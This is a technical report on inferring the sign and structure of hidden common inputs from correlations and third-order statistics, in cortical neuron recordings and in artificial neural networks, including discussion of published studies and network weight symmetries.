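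A linear model explains why. Let x be an outside disturbance averaged over the population, r the resulting change in the population's activity, and w the strength of the inhibitory feedback. For slow changes,

r = x − w r, so r = x / (1 + w).

With w = 5, feedback reduces the response to a sixth of what it would be without any connections, and its power to 1/36. If an independent signal of the same size replaces the feedback, it adds noise instead of opposing the disturbance. The power is then 1 + 25/36 times its value without connections, which is 61 times the power with real feedback.

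The same cancellation appears in the covariance of the input currents to two neurons, which is the sum of a part from shared sources and a part from correlations between different sources. Suppose all 10,000 neurons are inhibitory and each receives 1,000 inputs of equal strength. Each of the 100 shared sources contributes +1, in units of a source's variance times the square of the connection strength, for a total of +100. There are also about a million pairs of different sources, with one source in each pair feeding each neuron. With w = 5, each pair has a correlation of about −0.000097 in the model, so together the pairs contribute about −97. The resulting covariance is about 3, compared with 100 from the shared sources alone.

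Detecting a correlation that small at two standard errors would take roughly 400 million independent samples. Negligible correlations between pairs of sources can therefore hide almost all the effect of the shared sources.

When a network has both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, correlations between their spike trains are typically positive. Write C_EE for the average covariance of two excitatory neurons, C_II for two inhibitory ones, and C_EI for one of each. The part of the input covariance that comes from pairs of different sources is then proportional to

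C_EE − 2g C_EI + g² C_II,

where g is the total strength of inhibition relative to excitation. The middle term is negative because an excitatory source and an inhibitory source that fire together push the two receiving neurons in opposite directions.

Positive correlations between excitation and inhibition are not enough for cancellation. If all three covariances equalled C, the expression would be (1 − g)² C, which is never negative when C is positive. Cancellation occurs in the network because C_EE is larger than C_EI, which is larger than C_II. To test whether this order matters, Tetzlaff and colleagues recorded spike trains from a simulated network, shuffled the labels "excitatory" and "inhibitory" among them, and fed them into a second population. The second population's spikes were significantly more correlated than the intact network's.

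*The correlation structure of local neuronal networks intrinsically results from recurrent dynamics* (Helias, Tetzlaff and Diesmann, 2013) reports that inhibitory feedback reduced correlations between simulated neurons even when they received identical inputs from outside the network. Renart and colleagues had proposed that excitatory and inhibitory activity both follow the outside input so closely that their effects cancel. Helias and colleagues found that feedback, not this close tracking, determines how strongly the different cell types correlate. Under either explanation, a correlation near zero between two cortical neurons is weak evidence that they share little input.

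### Correlated groups with few direct connections

Negrón, Getz and colleagues, in *The mechanics of correlated variability in segregated cortical excitatory subnetworks*, tried to explain why two groups of excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex are more correlated with each other than their sparse connections would suggest. Kim and colleagues had studied these groups, which send their output to different visual areas. The probability of a connection was about 0.2 within each group but only 0.04 to 0.05 between them. From earlier experiments that linked connection probability to correlation, Negrón and colleagues estimated that neurons in different groups should have a correlation between −0.05 and 0. The measured average was 0.027, not far below the 0.035 to 0.04 within groups.

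Kim and colleagues reported correlations of the raw activity, which may partly reflect similar responses to the same stimuli. Negrón and colleagues instead modelled fluctuations around a steady response, because the two kinds of correlation had shown similar patterns in this and earlier studies. They looked for circuits in which the correlation between the groups' average activities exceeded 0.6, roughly the ratio of the between-group correlation to the within-group correlation.

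An unrecorded outside source that drives both groups works easily. In one example where it supplied 65% of the variance of the outside noise, it accounted for about 90% of the correlation between the groups. Without such a source, the result depends on inhibition. Suppose both groups connect to a single inhibitory population, and let u be the negative weight from inhibition to excitation and v the positive weight from excitation to inhibition. When connections are weak, inhibition contributes approximately

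u² + 2uv

to the covariance between the groups, in units of the noise variance. The term u² is positive because fluctuations in the inhibitory population push both groups the same way. The term 2uv is negative because activity in one group recruits inhibition that suppresses the other. With u = −1 and v = 0.07, the total is 0.86. With u = −0.05 and v = 2, it is about −0.20. So the same inhibitory population can make the groups rise and fall together or in opposition.

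Experiments suggest that excitation in the mouse cortex is strong enough that activity would grow uncontrollably without inhibition. In models with excitation this strong and a single inhibitory population, large positive correlations appeared only in a narrow range of connection weights close to instability. Negrón and colleagues then gave each excitatory group its own inhibitory population. They proved that the correlation between the groups was then positive whenever the network was stable, and they found that it was large over a wide range of weights. Connections between the two inhibitory populations increased the correlation further, while connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons of different groups reduced it.

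They prefer this circuit because it doesn't require finely tuned weights, and they cite evidence that some inhibitory cells in the mouse visual cortex connect more strongly to excitatory neurons with similar responses. They regard shared outside input as another kind of fine-tuning, since something has to supply the right correlations. This second argument is less convincing, because neurons in the same cortical area could easily share input from elsewhere. The measured correlation is compatible with both explanations, and choosing between them would require tracing the inhibitory connections.

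### Couplings inferred from partial recordings

Researchers often estimate how strongly each neuron acts on the others by fitting a statistical model to many spike trains at once. But even a large recording usually misses most of the circuit. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2017) derives an approximate formula for the resulting error. In this formula, the apparent coupling from one recorded neuron to another equals the true coupling plus a contribution from every path between them that runs only through unrecorded neurons.

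Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 directly and also excites a hidden neuron 3, which inhibits neuron 2. Write J21 for the coupling from neuron 1 to neuron 2, and so on, and let γ be the change in neuron 3's firing rate per unit of input. Ignoring any effect of neuron 3 on itself, the apparent coupling summed over time is

J21 + J23 γ J31.

If J21 = 1, J31 = 1, γ = 0.5 and J23 = −3, the total effect is −0.5, which is inhibitory even though the direct connection is excitatory. The apparent coupling would start out excitatory and then become inhibitory, because the path through neuron 3 takes longer. Different hidden circuits can also produce almost the same apparent coupling, as Brinkman and colleagues showed with a second circuit that contained two hidden neurons.

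They then calculated the errors for large random networks under two assumptions about how connection strength changes with the number of neurons, N. If the typical weight shrinks in proportion to 1/N, hidden neurons have a negligible effect in large networks. If it shrinks only as 1/√N, a scaling that experiments in cultured neural tissue support, the typical error can reach about half the typical size of the true couplings. The error is largest when connections are strong and the experimenter records only a small fraction of the network.

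With the stronger connections, the error depends on the fraction f of neurons recorded, not on their number. It is approximately proportional to √(1 − f), so recording 10% of the neurons instead of 1% reduces the error by only about 5%. Halving it would require recording about three quarters of the network.

These figures cover only part of the problem, because Brinkman and colleagues assumed that the experimenter could measure the apparent couplings perfectly and ignored fluctuations of the hidden neurons' input around its average. A hidden cell that drives two recorded neurons but receives no signal from either therefore adds nothing in their formula. But its fluctuations correlate the two spike trains, and that correlation can appear as a false direct coupling in a fitted model, as in Huang's example with two visible units.

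## What third-order statistics add, and what they assume

Reversing the signs of a hidden driver's loadings on two signals leaves their covariance unchanged, because the product of the signals' deviations keeps its sign. A product of three deviations changes sign, so third-order statistics can reveal whether a driver raises or lowers the signals it reaches, provided that the driver's distribution is skewed.

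### The third cumulant of two signals

The third cumulant of three signals is the average product of their deviations from their means. One signal can appear twice, so two signals are enough. In the two-signal model, with means subtracted,

cum(X1, X1, X2) = average of (a1 Z + e1)² (a2 Z + e2).

Multiplying this out gives six terms. One is a1² a2 Z³. Each of the other five contains Z, e1 or e2 to the first power, multiplied only by things independent of it, so it averages to zero. This leaves

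cum(X1, X1, X2) = a1² a2 κ3(Z),

where κ3(Z) is the average of Z³. It is positive if Z has a long tail of high values, negative if the long tail is on the low side, and zero if Z is symmetric. The noises drop out even if they are skewed themselves.

Since a1² is positive, the third cumulant has the sign of a2 when κ3(Z) is positive. For a driver that is either active (1) or silent (0), and active a fraction q of the time, the variance is q(1 − q) and κ3 is q(1 − q)(1 − 2q). Some examples with equal loadings on both signals:

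| Time driver is active | Both loadings | Covariance | Third cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | 0.09 | +0.072 |
| 10% | −1 | 0.09 | −0.072 |
| 50% | +1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | −1 | 0.09 | +0.072 |

The first two rows have the same covariance, but the third cumulant distinguishes a driver that raises the signals from one that lowers them. A driver that is active half the time is symmetric, so its third cumulant is zero whether it raises or lowers the signals. The first and last rows agree in both columns because a driver that lowers the signals 90% of the time has the same fluctuations as one that raises them 10% of the time. We therefore need to know which way the driver is skewed to find the sign of the loadings.

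Skewness also lets us find the sizes of the loadings from only two signals, which covariance alone does not. Dividing cum(X1, X2, X2), which is a1 a2² κ3(Z), by cum(X1, X1, X2) gives a2/a1. When Z has variance 1, the covariance gives a1 a2, and this product and the ratio together determine both sizes. Settings A and B from the start of the report, which have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 in opposite orders, have ratios of 0.625 and 1.6, so a skewed driver would have made them distinguishable.

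However, third cumulants are harder to estimate than covariances, especially when the driver is weak. Suppose the driver is active 10% of the time and acts on two signals with mostly Gaussian noise, and that the driver and both signals are scaled to variance 1. With loadings of 0.3, it takes roughly 500 independent samples to detect the covariance at two standard errors and 1,600 to detect the third cumulant. With loadings of 0.1, these numbers rise to 40,000 and more than a million.

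The third-order effects of several drivers can also cancel, because the third cumulants of independent drivers add. If an exciter with a loading of +1 on both signals and an inhibitor with a loading of −1 on both are each active 10% of the time, they contribute 0.072 and −0.072. These sum to zero, while the covariance is 0.18. A driver that is itself the sum of many small independent inputs is nearly Gaussian, so it has little skewness for third-order statistics to detect.

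### Independent component analysis

With several hidden drivers, covariances don't determine the rotation of the loadings. Independent component analysis (ICA) can determine it if the drivers are independent and non-Gaussian, because rotating such drivers makes them dependent.

If Z1 and Z2 are two fair coins, each with the value 1 or −1, the same 45-degree rotation as before gives W1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and W2 = (Z2 − Z1)/√2. When the coins match, W1 is 1.41 or −1.41 and W2 is 0. When they differ, W1 is 0 and W2 is 1.41 or −1.41. W1 and W2 are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because knowing either one tells you whether the other is 0. The only rotations that give independent variables are those that return the original coins, possibly with their order or signs changed. If the drivers are Gaussian, every rotation gives independent variables, so independence can't identify the original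 drivers.

An ICA algorithm searches for the rotation that makes its outputs as independent as possible. Many versions do this by making each output as far from Gaussian as possible, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. The coins have no skewness, so the algorithm would have to use other statistics, such as fourth-order ones.

The standard version assumes that the signals are linear mixtures of the drivers, that there are at least as many signals as drivers, that at most one driver is Gaussian, and that there is no appreciable noise. Neural recordings usually do have appreciable noise. If each signal has its own noise, each noise is an extra source, so there are more sources than signals. The loadings can still be identifiable, but estimating them is much harder.

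ICA doesn't determine the sign of each driver. Flipping the sign of Z1 and all its loadings leaves the signals unchanged and Z1 still independent of Z2. If the drivers are skewed and we know that each has its long tail on the high side, we can flip any output whose long tail is on the low side. For symmetric drivers such as the coins, we can't determine the sign from any passive recording of the signals.

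### Direct causes and hidden drivers

Non-Gaussian data can also help to tell a direct cause from a hidden one. An earlier section described three causal arrangements that all give two signals variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.42. If the variable at the start of each arrangement is skewed, the ratio cum(X1, X2, X2)/cum(X1, X1, X2) distinguishes them:

| Arrangement | Ratio of third cumulants |
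|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 with weight 0.42 | 0.42 |
| A driver causes both, with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.86 |
| X2 causes X1 with weight 0.42 | 2.38 |

The ratio is a2/a1 in every row. A direct cause behaves like a driver with a loading of 1 on itself and no noise, so the loadings are 1 and 0.42 in the first row, and 0.42 and 1 in the last. Any single driver with some noise in both signals gives a ratio between the ratios in those two rows.

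Another way to use non-Gaussianity is to predict X2 from X1 with a straight line and examine the errors. If X1 causes X2 linearly, the errors are independent of X1. In the other two arrangements, the errors are uncorrelated with X1 but not independent of it, except in special cases such as Gaussian data. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) infers causal directions from this kind of asymmetry. Its basic form assumes no hidden common drivers, but later extensions relax this assumption.

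Allowing a direct connection and a hidden driver at the same time brings some ambiguity back. Suppose

X1 = Z + e1

X2 = 0.3 X1 + 0.5 Z + e2.

X2 then contains 0.8 Z + 0.3 e1, plus its own noise. From non-Gaussian data we could learn that two independent sources make up X1, and that X2 contains one with weight 0.8 and the other with weight 0.3. But we wouldn't know which source is the common driver. If it is the one with weight 0.3, then X1's direct effect on X2 is 0.8 and the driver's is −0.5. Both versions predict the same data, although the hidden driver's direct effect on X2 is positive in one and negative in the other.

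The same ambiguity arises when there is a hidden driver but no direct connection. The resulting data would also fit a model with a direct connection, in which a second hidden influence exactly cancels that connection's effect on one source. We can dismiss this as an unlikely coincidence, as with the finely balanced connections that satisfy the tetrad equations, but the data don't exclude it.

### Why spikes require a third cell

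All of this assumes linear signals with many possible values. Neurophysiologists often record only whether a cell fires in each short time bin, and then a third cumulant from two cells adds nothing. If X is 0 or 1 with mean μ, then

(X − μ)² = (1 − 2μ)(X − μ) + μ(1 − μ).

Multiplying by the second cell's deviation and averaging gives

cum(X1, X1, X2) = (1 − 2μ1) Cov(X1, X2).

If two cells each fire in fewer than half the bins and have a positive covariance, their third cumulant is always positive, whether they share excitation or inhibition.

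A third cell does add something. Suppose a driver is active in a fraction q of bins and changes the firing probability of three cells from p0 to p1, and the cells are otherwise independent. Then

cum(X1, X2, X3) = q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)(p1 − p0)³.

An earlier example compared complete inhibition, which lowers the firing probability from 0.05 to 0 in 10% of bins, with weak excitation, which raises it from 0.04 to 0.09 in 10% of bins. Recordings from two cells could not distinguish them, but recordings from three can, because the third cumulant is −0.000009 for the inhibition and +0.000009 for the excitation. Telling these values apart at two standard errors would take about a million independent bins, or well over an hour of recording with 5-millisecond bins.

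Stronger drivers are easier to detect, but a third cell doesn't remove the earlier ambiguity between rare excitation and inhibition with short pauses. Suppose three cells each fire in 9.5% of bins, with a covariance of 0.0182 between each pair and a third cumulant of 0.0066. Writing c for the covariance and k for the third cumulant, the two formulas give

q(1 − q) = c³/(k² + 4c³) = 0.09,

which has two solutions. If q is 0.1, the driver raises the firing probability from 0.05 to 0.5 in 10% of bins. If q is 0.9, the driver lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05 in 90% of bins.

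More cells don't help. With n cells, the probability that a particular set of k of them fires and the rest stay silent is

0.1 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ

in both cases. The recording can show that the cells alternate between a busy state and a quiet one, how long they spend in each, and how often they fire. It can't show which of the two states the driver produces. That requires an assumption about how often the driver is active.

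Frequent inhibition may be more plausible if each spike's effect lasts longer than one bin and the spikes come from several cells. If spikes came at random and each acted for only one 5-millisecond bin, a single inhibitory cell would have to fire about 460 times a second to be active in 90% of bins. If each spike suppressed the recorded cells for 30 milliseconds, about 77 spikes a second would be enough, and eight inhibitory cells firing ten times a second could supply them.

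### Four patterns of shared input

Shomali and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that shared inputs are rare, and use the joint firing of three cells to infer whether the input is excitatory or inhibitory and how it is wired. They use a leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold and the voltage otherwise decays towards rest with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A noisy background, representing many weak synapses, keeps the voltage near the threshold. They add a brief shared signal of adjustable strength to this background.

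They had an exact formula for the timing of the next spike after such a signal. They used it to calculate the probability that a cell fires at least once within a window after the signal, and the probability that it fires without a signal. These correspond to p1 and p0 above. If signals arrive λ times a second and each bin lasts Δ seconds, then q = λΔ. For example, five signals a second and 5-millisecond bins give q = 0.025.

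For three cells they measured the triple-wise interaction

θ123 = log[P111 P001 P010 P100 / (P110 P101 P011 P000)],

where P110 is the probability that the first two cells fire and the third doesn't, and so on. Nakahara and Amari, in *Information-Geometric Measure for Neural Spikes*, developed a way of separating such interactions from pairwise ones. A value of zero means that the cells' firing rates and pairwise interactions fully account for how often all three fire together. A positive value means that they do so more often than this, and a negative value less often.

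Shomali and colleagues compared one input shared by all three cells with three independent inputs, each shared by a different pair. Each arrangement can be excitatory or inhibitory. All four combinations make the pairwise interactions positive, but their triple-wise interactions differ. The last column below gives values from a simple, extreme example. Each cell fires with probability 0.1 when it gets no shared input, and each shared input is active in 5% of bins. An excitatory input always makes its cells fire, and an inhibitory one silences them completely.

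| Shared input | Pattern that becomes more common | Sign of θ123 | θ123 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation to all three | All three fire | Positive | +3.98 |
| Inhibition to all three | All three are silent | Negative | −0.07 |
| Excitation to pairs | Two fire, one is silent | Negative | −2.28 |
| Inhibition to pairs | Two are silent, one fires | Positive | +0.001 |

A negative triple-wise interaction could therefore come from inhibition of all three cells or excitation of pairs, and we have to use its size to tell which. The floor effect limits how large an interaction inhibition can produce, because cells that fire in only 10% of bins have little activity for an inhibitor to remove.

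Shomali and colleagues plotted θ123 against the pairwise interaction and calculated a region for each kind of input. The two inhibitory regions are tiny and close to the origin. For a very strong input, the edge of each region doesn't depend on the neuron model. They also simulated a much more detailed model of a cell from the touch area of the rat cortex. Excitatory inputs, unless very weak, gave results inside the predicted regions. Inhibitory inputs gave small, noisy interactions that were hard to distinguish from those of cells with no shared input.

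The comparison works only over a limited range of bin sizes. In long bins, a cell is likely to fire at least once whether or not a signal arrives, so the interactions weaken. In 1-millisecond bins, the bins are no longer a simple mixture of "signal" and "no signal", because a cell that hasn't fired yet carries the changed voltage into the next bin.

The firing rate matters just as much. Swapping firing and silence in every bin turns inhibition of cells that fire with probability 0.9 into excitation of cells that fire with probability 0.1, and reverses the sign of θ123. As with two cells, inhibition therefore produces stronger interactions than excitation does at high firing rates. Shomali and colleagues found that inhibiting all three cells and exciting pairs have about equally large effects when the spontaneous firing probability is near 0.5.

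### Two measures with opposite signs

The third cumulant and θ123 both describe how three cells fire together, but they can have opposite signs. Take three cells that share the rare excitation described above, which raises their firing probability from 0.05 to 0.5 in 10% of bins. The probabilities are:

| Cells that fire | Probability of each such pattern | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7841 | 1 |
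| One | 0.0531 | 3 |
| Two | 0.0146 | 3 |
| Three | 0.0126 | 1 |

The third cumulant is 0.45³ × 0.072, or +0.0066. But

θ123 = log[0.0126 × 0.0531³ / (0.7841 × 0.0146³)],

which is −0.26 with the unrounded probabilities. By the table of four patterns, a single excitatory input to all three cells should have made it positive.

The signs differ because the two measures have different baselines. With the same firing rates and covariances, the third cumulant would be zero if all three cells fired together in 0.61% of bins, and θ123 would be zero if they did so in 1.34%. The observed value is 1.26%, so the cumulant is positive and θ123 is negative.

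If the same excitation occurs in only 2.5% of bins, as with five inputs a second in 5-millisecond bins, θ123 is +0.92, consistent with the four patterns. In this example, θ123 turns negative once the driver is active in just under 8% of bins. So even for a known excitatory driver, predicting the sign of θ123 requires assuming that shared inputs are rare.

### Neurons in monkey and mouse visual cortex

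In *Sparse coding and high-order correlations in fine-scale cortical networks*, Ohiorhenuan, Mechler and colleagues (2010) recorded from the primary visual cortex of 12 anaesthetised macaques that were shown random checkerboards. They used tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that can pick up several nearby cells at once. For cells more than 300 micrometres apart, a model with only firing rates and pairwise interactions fitted 79 of 80 groups of three. For closer cells, it failed in 15 of 38 recordings, including 5 of 23 groups of three. They counted a failure when a minute of data favoured the observed frequencies over the model by more than 32 to 1.

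A tetrode misses spikes that two cells fire within 1.2 milliseconds of each other. This makes joint firing look too rare, but it should have little effect on θ123. To correct for the missed spikes in 10-millisecond bins, Ohiorhenuan and colleagues multiplied the number of times two cells fired together by about 1.29, and the number for three cells by about 2.14. The ratio in θ123 has one triple probability in the numerator and three pair probabilities in the denominator, so these corrections nearly cancel (2.14/1.29³ is almost 1).

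The nearby cells often had positive pairwise interactions and strongly negative triple-wise ones. Ohiorhenuan and Victor suggested that inhibitory cells that reach many of their neighbours might cause this. The idea is intuitive because shared inhibition would silence the cells together.

Shomali and colleagues rejected this explanation. When they placed the monkey data on their map, most of the nearby groups fell in the regions for excitation to pairs, where two or three of the pairs share an input. Their interactions were too strong for the inhibitory region. Cells with lower firing rates also had stronger interactions, which fits excitation to pairs but not inhibition of all three.

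They then analysed recordings from awake mice watching moving stripes. In each of the five mice with the most recorded neurons, they examined every group of three among the five cells that fired most. Their statistical model let the firing rates vary over time, so that shared responses to the stripes wouldn't look like interactions. The groups with significant interactions were again most consistent with excitatory input shared by pairs of cells.

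The mouse result is weaker evidence against shared inhibition than it may seem. The cells fired only 3 to 6 times a second, and at such rates shared inhibition produces very small interactions. The summary of the five mice includes only groups with significant interactions, so it would probably leave out cells that share inhibition. Shomali and colleagues also expect inhibition of all three cells to be hard to detect at low firing rates if pairs of those cells also share excitation.

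The spacing of the cells also limits the monkey result. Shared inhibition in the cortex mostly reaches cells within about 100 micrometres of each other, and Shomali and colleagues estimated a less than 7% chance that three cells on one tetrode were all within that distance. They conclude that the data don't rule out shared inhibition in smaller circuits.

The excitation can also come from one of the recorded cells, so a strongly negative θ123 does not prove that a hidden cell supplied it. Shomali and colleagues simulated all 16 ways of directly connecting three neurons that also received common inhibition. Whenever one of the three excited the other two, θ123 became strongly negative, and it became more negative with each additional cell that did so.

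### Inhibition and symmetric input as rival explanations

The case against shared inhibition in the monkeys depends on how often the inhibitor is active. If an inhibitor silences all three cells in a fraction q of bins, and each cell otherwise fires with probability p, the formula for θ123 simplifies to

θ123 = −log[1 + q / ((1 − q)(1 − p)³)].

Shomali and colleagues assumed five shared inputs a second and used 10-millisecond bins for the monkey data, so q was 0.05. With their estimates of p for these cells, between 0.1 and 0.5, even complete inhibition gives a θ123 no stronger than −0.35. If the inhibitor is instead active in half the bins and p is 0.2, θ123 is −1.08 and the pairwise interaction is +0.94. The cells then fire in 10% of bins, which is within the range for the monkeys. Frequent inhibition can produce a strong negative triple-wise interaction in cells that rarely fire.

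A shared input can also produce the observed signs without being skewed. Suppose a driver is low in 25% of bins, average in 50% and high in 25%, and that each of three cells fires with probability 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 at these levels. The firing probability is skewed even though the driver is symmetric, because cells with a threshold respond more to a rise in input than to a fall. The pairwise interaction is +0.79 and θ123 is −0.49, the same signs as in the cortex, while the third cumulant is +0.0004. If the driver inhibits the cells, so that they fire most when it is low, the probability of every joint firing pattern stays the same.

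*A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (Leen and Shea-Brown, 2019) studied this effect in simulated spiking cells that shared a Gaussian input. Each cell fired in 10% of 10-millisecond bins, and each pair had a correlation of 0.1. A model with only firing rates and pairwise interactions described small groups well but failed badly for groups of more than about 30 cells. A much simpler model, in which cells fire whenever correlated Gaussian variables are above a threshold, reproduced almost exactly how many cells fired together.

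Higher-order interactions between spikes therefore don't prove that the hidden input is skewed. The departure from the pairwise model also grew as the cells' firing rate fell, so excitation of pairs isn't the only possible explanation for the stronger interactions of slow-firing cells in the monkeys.

Shomali and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold model can produce positive pairwise and negative triple-wise interactions. They prefer their own model because it describes how a cell's voltage changes over time and lets them compare different kinds of wiring. Those are good reasons to use it for testing ideas about circuits, but they don't show that the cortical data came from rare excitatory inputs rather than a symmetric fluctuation shared by all the cells.

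## What counts as a hidden driver in an artificial neural network

A common driver in the brain is usually hidden because no electrode reaches it. An artificial network has no such inaccessible places, since anyone with the weights and the inputs can calculate every activation. A driver can still go unmeasured, either because an analysis leaves it out or because nobody knows which quantity to calculate. There are three main candidates:

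- an upstream unit that feeds both of the units under study but isn't part of the analysis
- a property of the training or test inputs that nobody labelled, such as whether a text is a recipe
- a feature in superposition, which has a direction in activation space but no unit of its own

They can overlap. The recipe property might act on two units through a feature that is spread over dozens of upstream units.

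| Candidate | What researchers can record | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream unit | Its activation and its weights to both units | Nothing, once they include it |
| Unlabelled property | The full text of every input | Which property matters |
| Feature in superposition | The activations it is spread over | Its direction, and its strength for each input |

The sign of a driver's effect also means something different for an upstream unit than for a property of the input. Many units apply a ReLU, a function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a unit is either silent or active, so the sign of each outgoing weight shows whether its activity raises or lowers the receiving unit's input. A property of the input has no natural zero, so the sign depends on how we name the property, as it did for the depression questionnaire. If a unit responds more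 to recipes than to other texts, "is a recipe" raises its activation and "is not a recipe" lowers it.

Correlations between units can fail to reveal features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues found five features stored in two dimensions as a pentagon. If one corner lies on the first unit's axis, the other four features act on both units. A feature at angle θ has loadings of cos θ and sin θ, so it contributes cos θ sin θ to the covariance if its variance is 1. The four contributions are 0.29, −0.48, 0.48 and −0.29, which add up to zero. So if the features are independent and equally variable, the two units are uncorrelated despite sharing four drivers. Even someone who knew all five directions couldn't calculate the five features' strengths from two activations without another assumption, such as that few features are active at once.

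### The covariance of two pre-activations

A unit's pre-activation is the total it computes before applying its nonlinear function. If x lists the outputs of the previous layer, and w1 and w2 list the weights of two units, the pre-activations are

z1 = w1ᵀx + b1

z2 = w2ᵀx + b2.

Here w1ᵀx is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and b1 and b2 are constants called biases. Let μ be the average of x. Subtracting the means removes the biases and leaves w1ᵀ(x − μ) and w2ᵀ(x − μ). The covariance is the average of their product, w1ᵀ(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀw2. The weights are constant, so we can take them outside the average, which gives

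Cov(z1, z2) = w1ᵀ Σ w2.

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so Σij is the covariance of inputs i and j. The formula is exact for any input distribution.

The covariance between two units' summed inputs is the sum of w1i w2j Σij over all pairs of inputs, where w1i and w2j are the units' weights on inputs i and j, and Σij is the covariance between those inputs. The terms with i = j come from inputs that both units use, called structural common input. The other terms come from different inputs that vary together, called functional common input. Physiologists struggle to separate these two parts, but researchers can calculate both in an artificial network.

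For example, two inputs might each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The first unit receives only the first input, with w1 = (1, 0), and the second unit receives only the second, with w2 = (0, 1). The units have no input in common, yet their pre-activations have a correlation of 0.8. Changing the weights to (−1, 0) and (0, −1) leaves this correlation the same because the two minus signs cancel. Conversely, units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) share both inputs, but their covariance is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.

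Similar weights are therefore distinct from similar activity, and *Beyond topography* (2025) measures the two separately. It calculates how strongly each unit's incoming weights correlate with its neighbours' weights, and how strongly its activations correlate with theirs, for units arranged in an 11 × 11 grid in a convolutional network (a type often used for images).

If the driver is an upstream unit, its outgoing weights show which way it pushes each target. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial units generally don't obey Dale's law, so one unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights. A single upstream unit can therefore push two others in opposite directions.

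If the driver is an unlabelled property, reading the weights leaves a researcher with the same problem one layer earlier. In the example, the two inputs might have a correlation of 0.8 because some property of the text raises both, with loadings of 0.89, or because it lowers both, with loadings of −0.89. The matrix Σ is the same in either case. A researcher could tell which is true by comparing the average inputs for texts with and without the property, but would first have to know what the property is.

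Since Σ depends on the data, even an untrained network has correlated units. Suppose two units receive the same 100 inputs, which have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Each unit has random weights whose squares add up to 1. If each unit's weights also add up to 1, the correlation between the units is about 0.5. If one unit's weights add up to −1 instead, the correlation is about −0.5.

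According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found apparent responses to social situations. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For correlated units, an obvious alternative is an untrained network that receives the same inputs.

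### What a ReLU does to the covariance

Researchers often record activations rather than pre-activations, and a ReLU brings back the floor effect. Suppose two units each have a resting pre-activation of −1, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to represent their other inputs. A driver is active for 10% of inputs and adds either +2 or −2 to both pre-activations.

For a pre-activation with mean m, the average output of the ReLU is

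f(m) = m Φ(m) + φ(m),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below m. The covariance of the two activations is 0.1 × 0.9 times the square of the change in this average:

| Driver adds | Average output, driver silent | Average output, driver active | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.083 | 1.083 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.083 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |

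Both covariances are positive, but the first is about 145 times as large as the second. The pre-activations have a covariance of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.26 in both cases.

Shared inhibition produced the stronger correlation in neurons that fire at very high rates, because a firing probability can't rise above 1. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so this reversal doesn't occur. If the resting pre-activation is +1, the covariances are 0.33 for shared excitation and 0.09 for shared inhibition. At higher resting values, both approach 0.36.

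Recording the pre-activations avoids the floor. Because pre-activations can take many values, it also makes a third-order test possible with only two units. The third cumulant is 0.58 for the exciting driver, with loadings of 2, and −0.58 for the inhibiting driver, with loadings of −2. The test still assumes that the driver is active less than half the time. If the driver is an upstream unit, researchers can check how often it is active.

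### Which signs the network's function fixes

A negative weight seems to settle which way a driver pushes, but for some units its sign is a convention too. The function tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If a tanh unit has incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a, then

(−a) tanh(−wᵀx − b) = a tanh(wᵀx + b).

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that, for any odd activation function, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights and biases, also leaves the output unchanged. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) notes that these changes form a finite group, which has 2³ × 3! = 48 members for a single layer of three units.

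Suppose a hidden driver is a tanh unit that acts on two later units with weights of 0.8 and 0.5. If its activation is reversed in sign and its weights are changed to −0.8 and −0.5, the later units behave as before, but an increase in the driver now lowers them. Two versions of a network can therefore compute the same function and differ in the driver's sign. Reversing one of the later units instead would reverse the sign of their correlation, again without changing the network's output.

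ReLU units allow less freedom. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the whole family of such rescalings. They change the size of a unit's activation but not its correlations with other units. A negative factor doesn't work, because a unit with z = 2 outputs 2, but reversing the signs of its weights and bias makes z = −2, and the unit then outputs 0.

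*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) showed that some ReLU networks have symmetries besides reordering and positive rescaling. In its experiments with freshly initialised networks, these were more common in deeper networks and rarer in wider ones. Some of these symmetries can reverse the signs of weights. For example, three units could have incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), no biases, and outgoing weights of 1. Because the incoming weights add up to zero, reversing all their signs leaves the total output unchanged for every input. For the input (2, 1), the units output 2, 1 and 0 before the reversal and 0, 0 and 3 after it. This requires the weights to balance exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a trained network.

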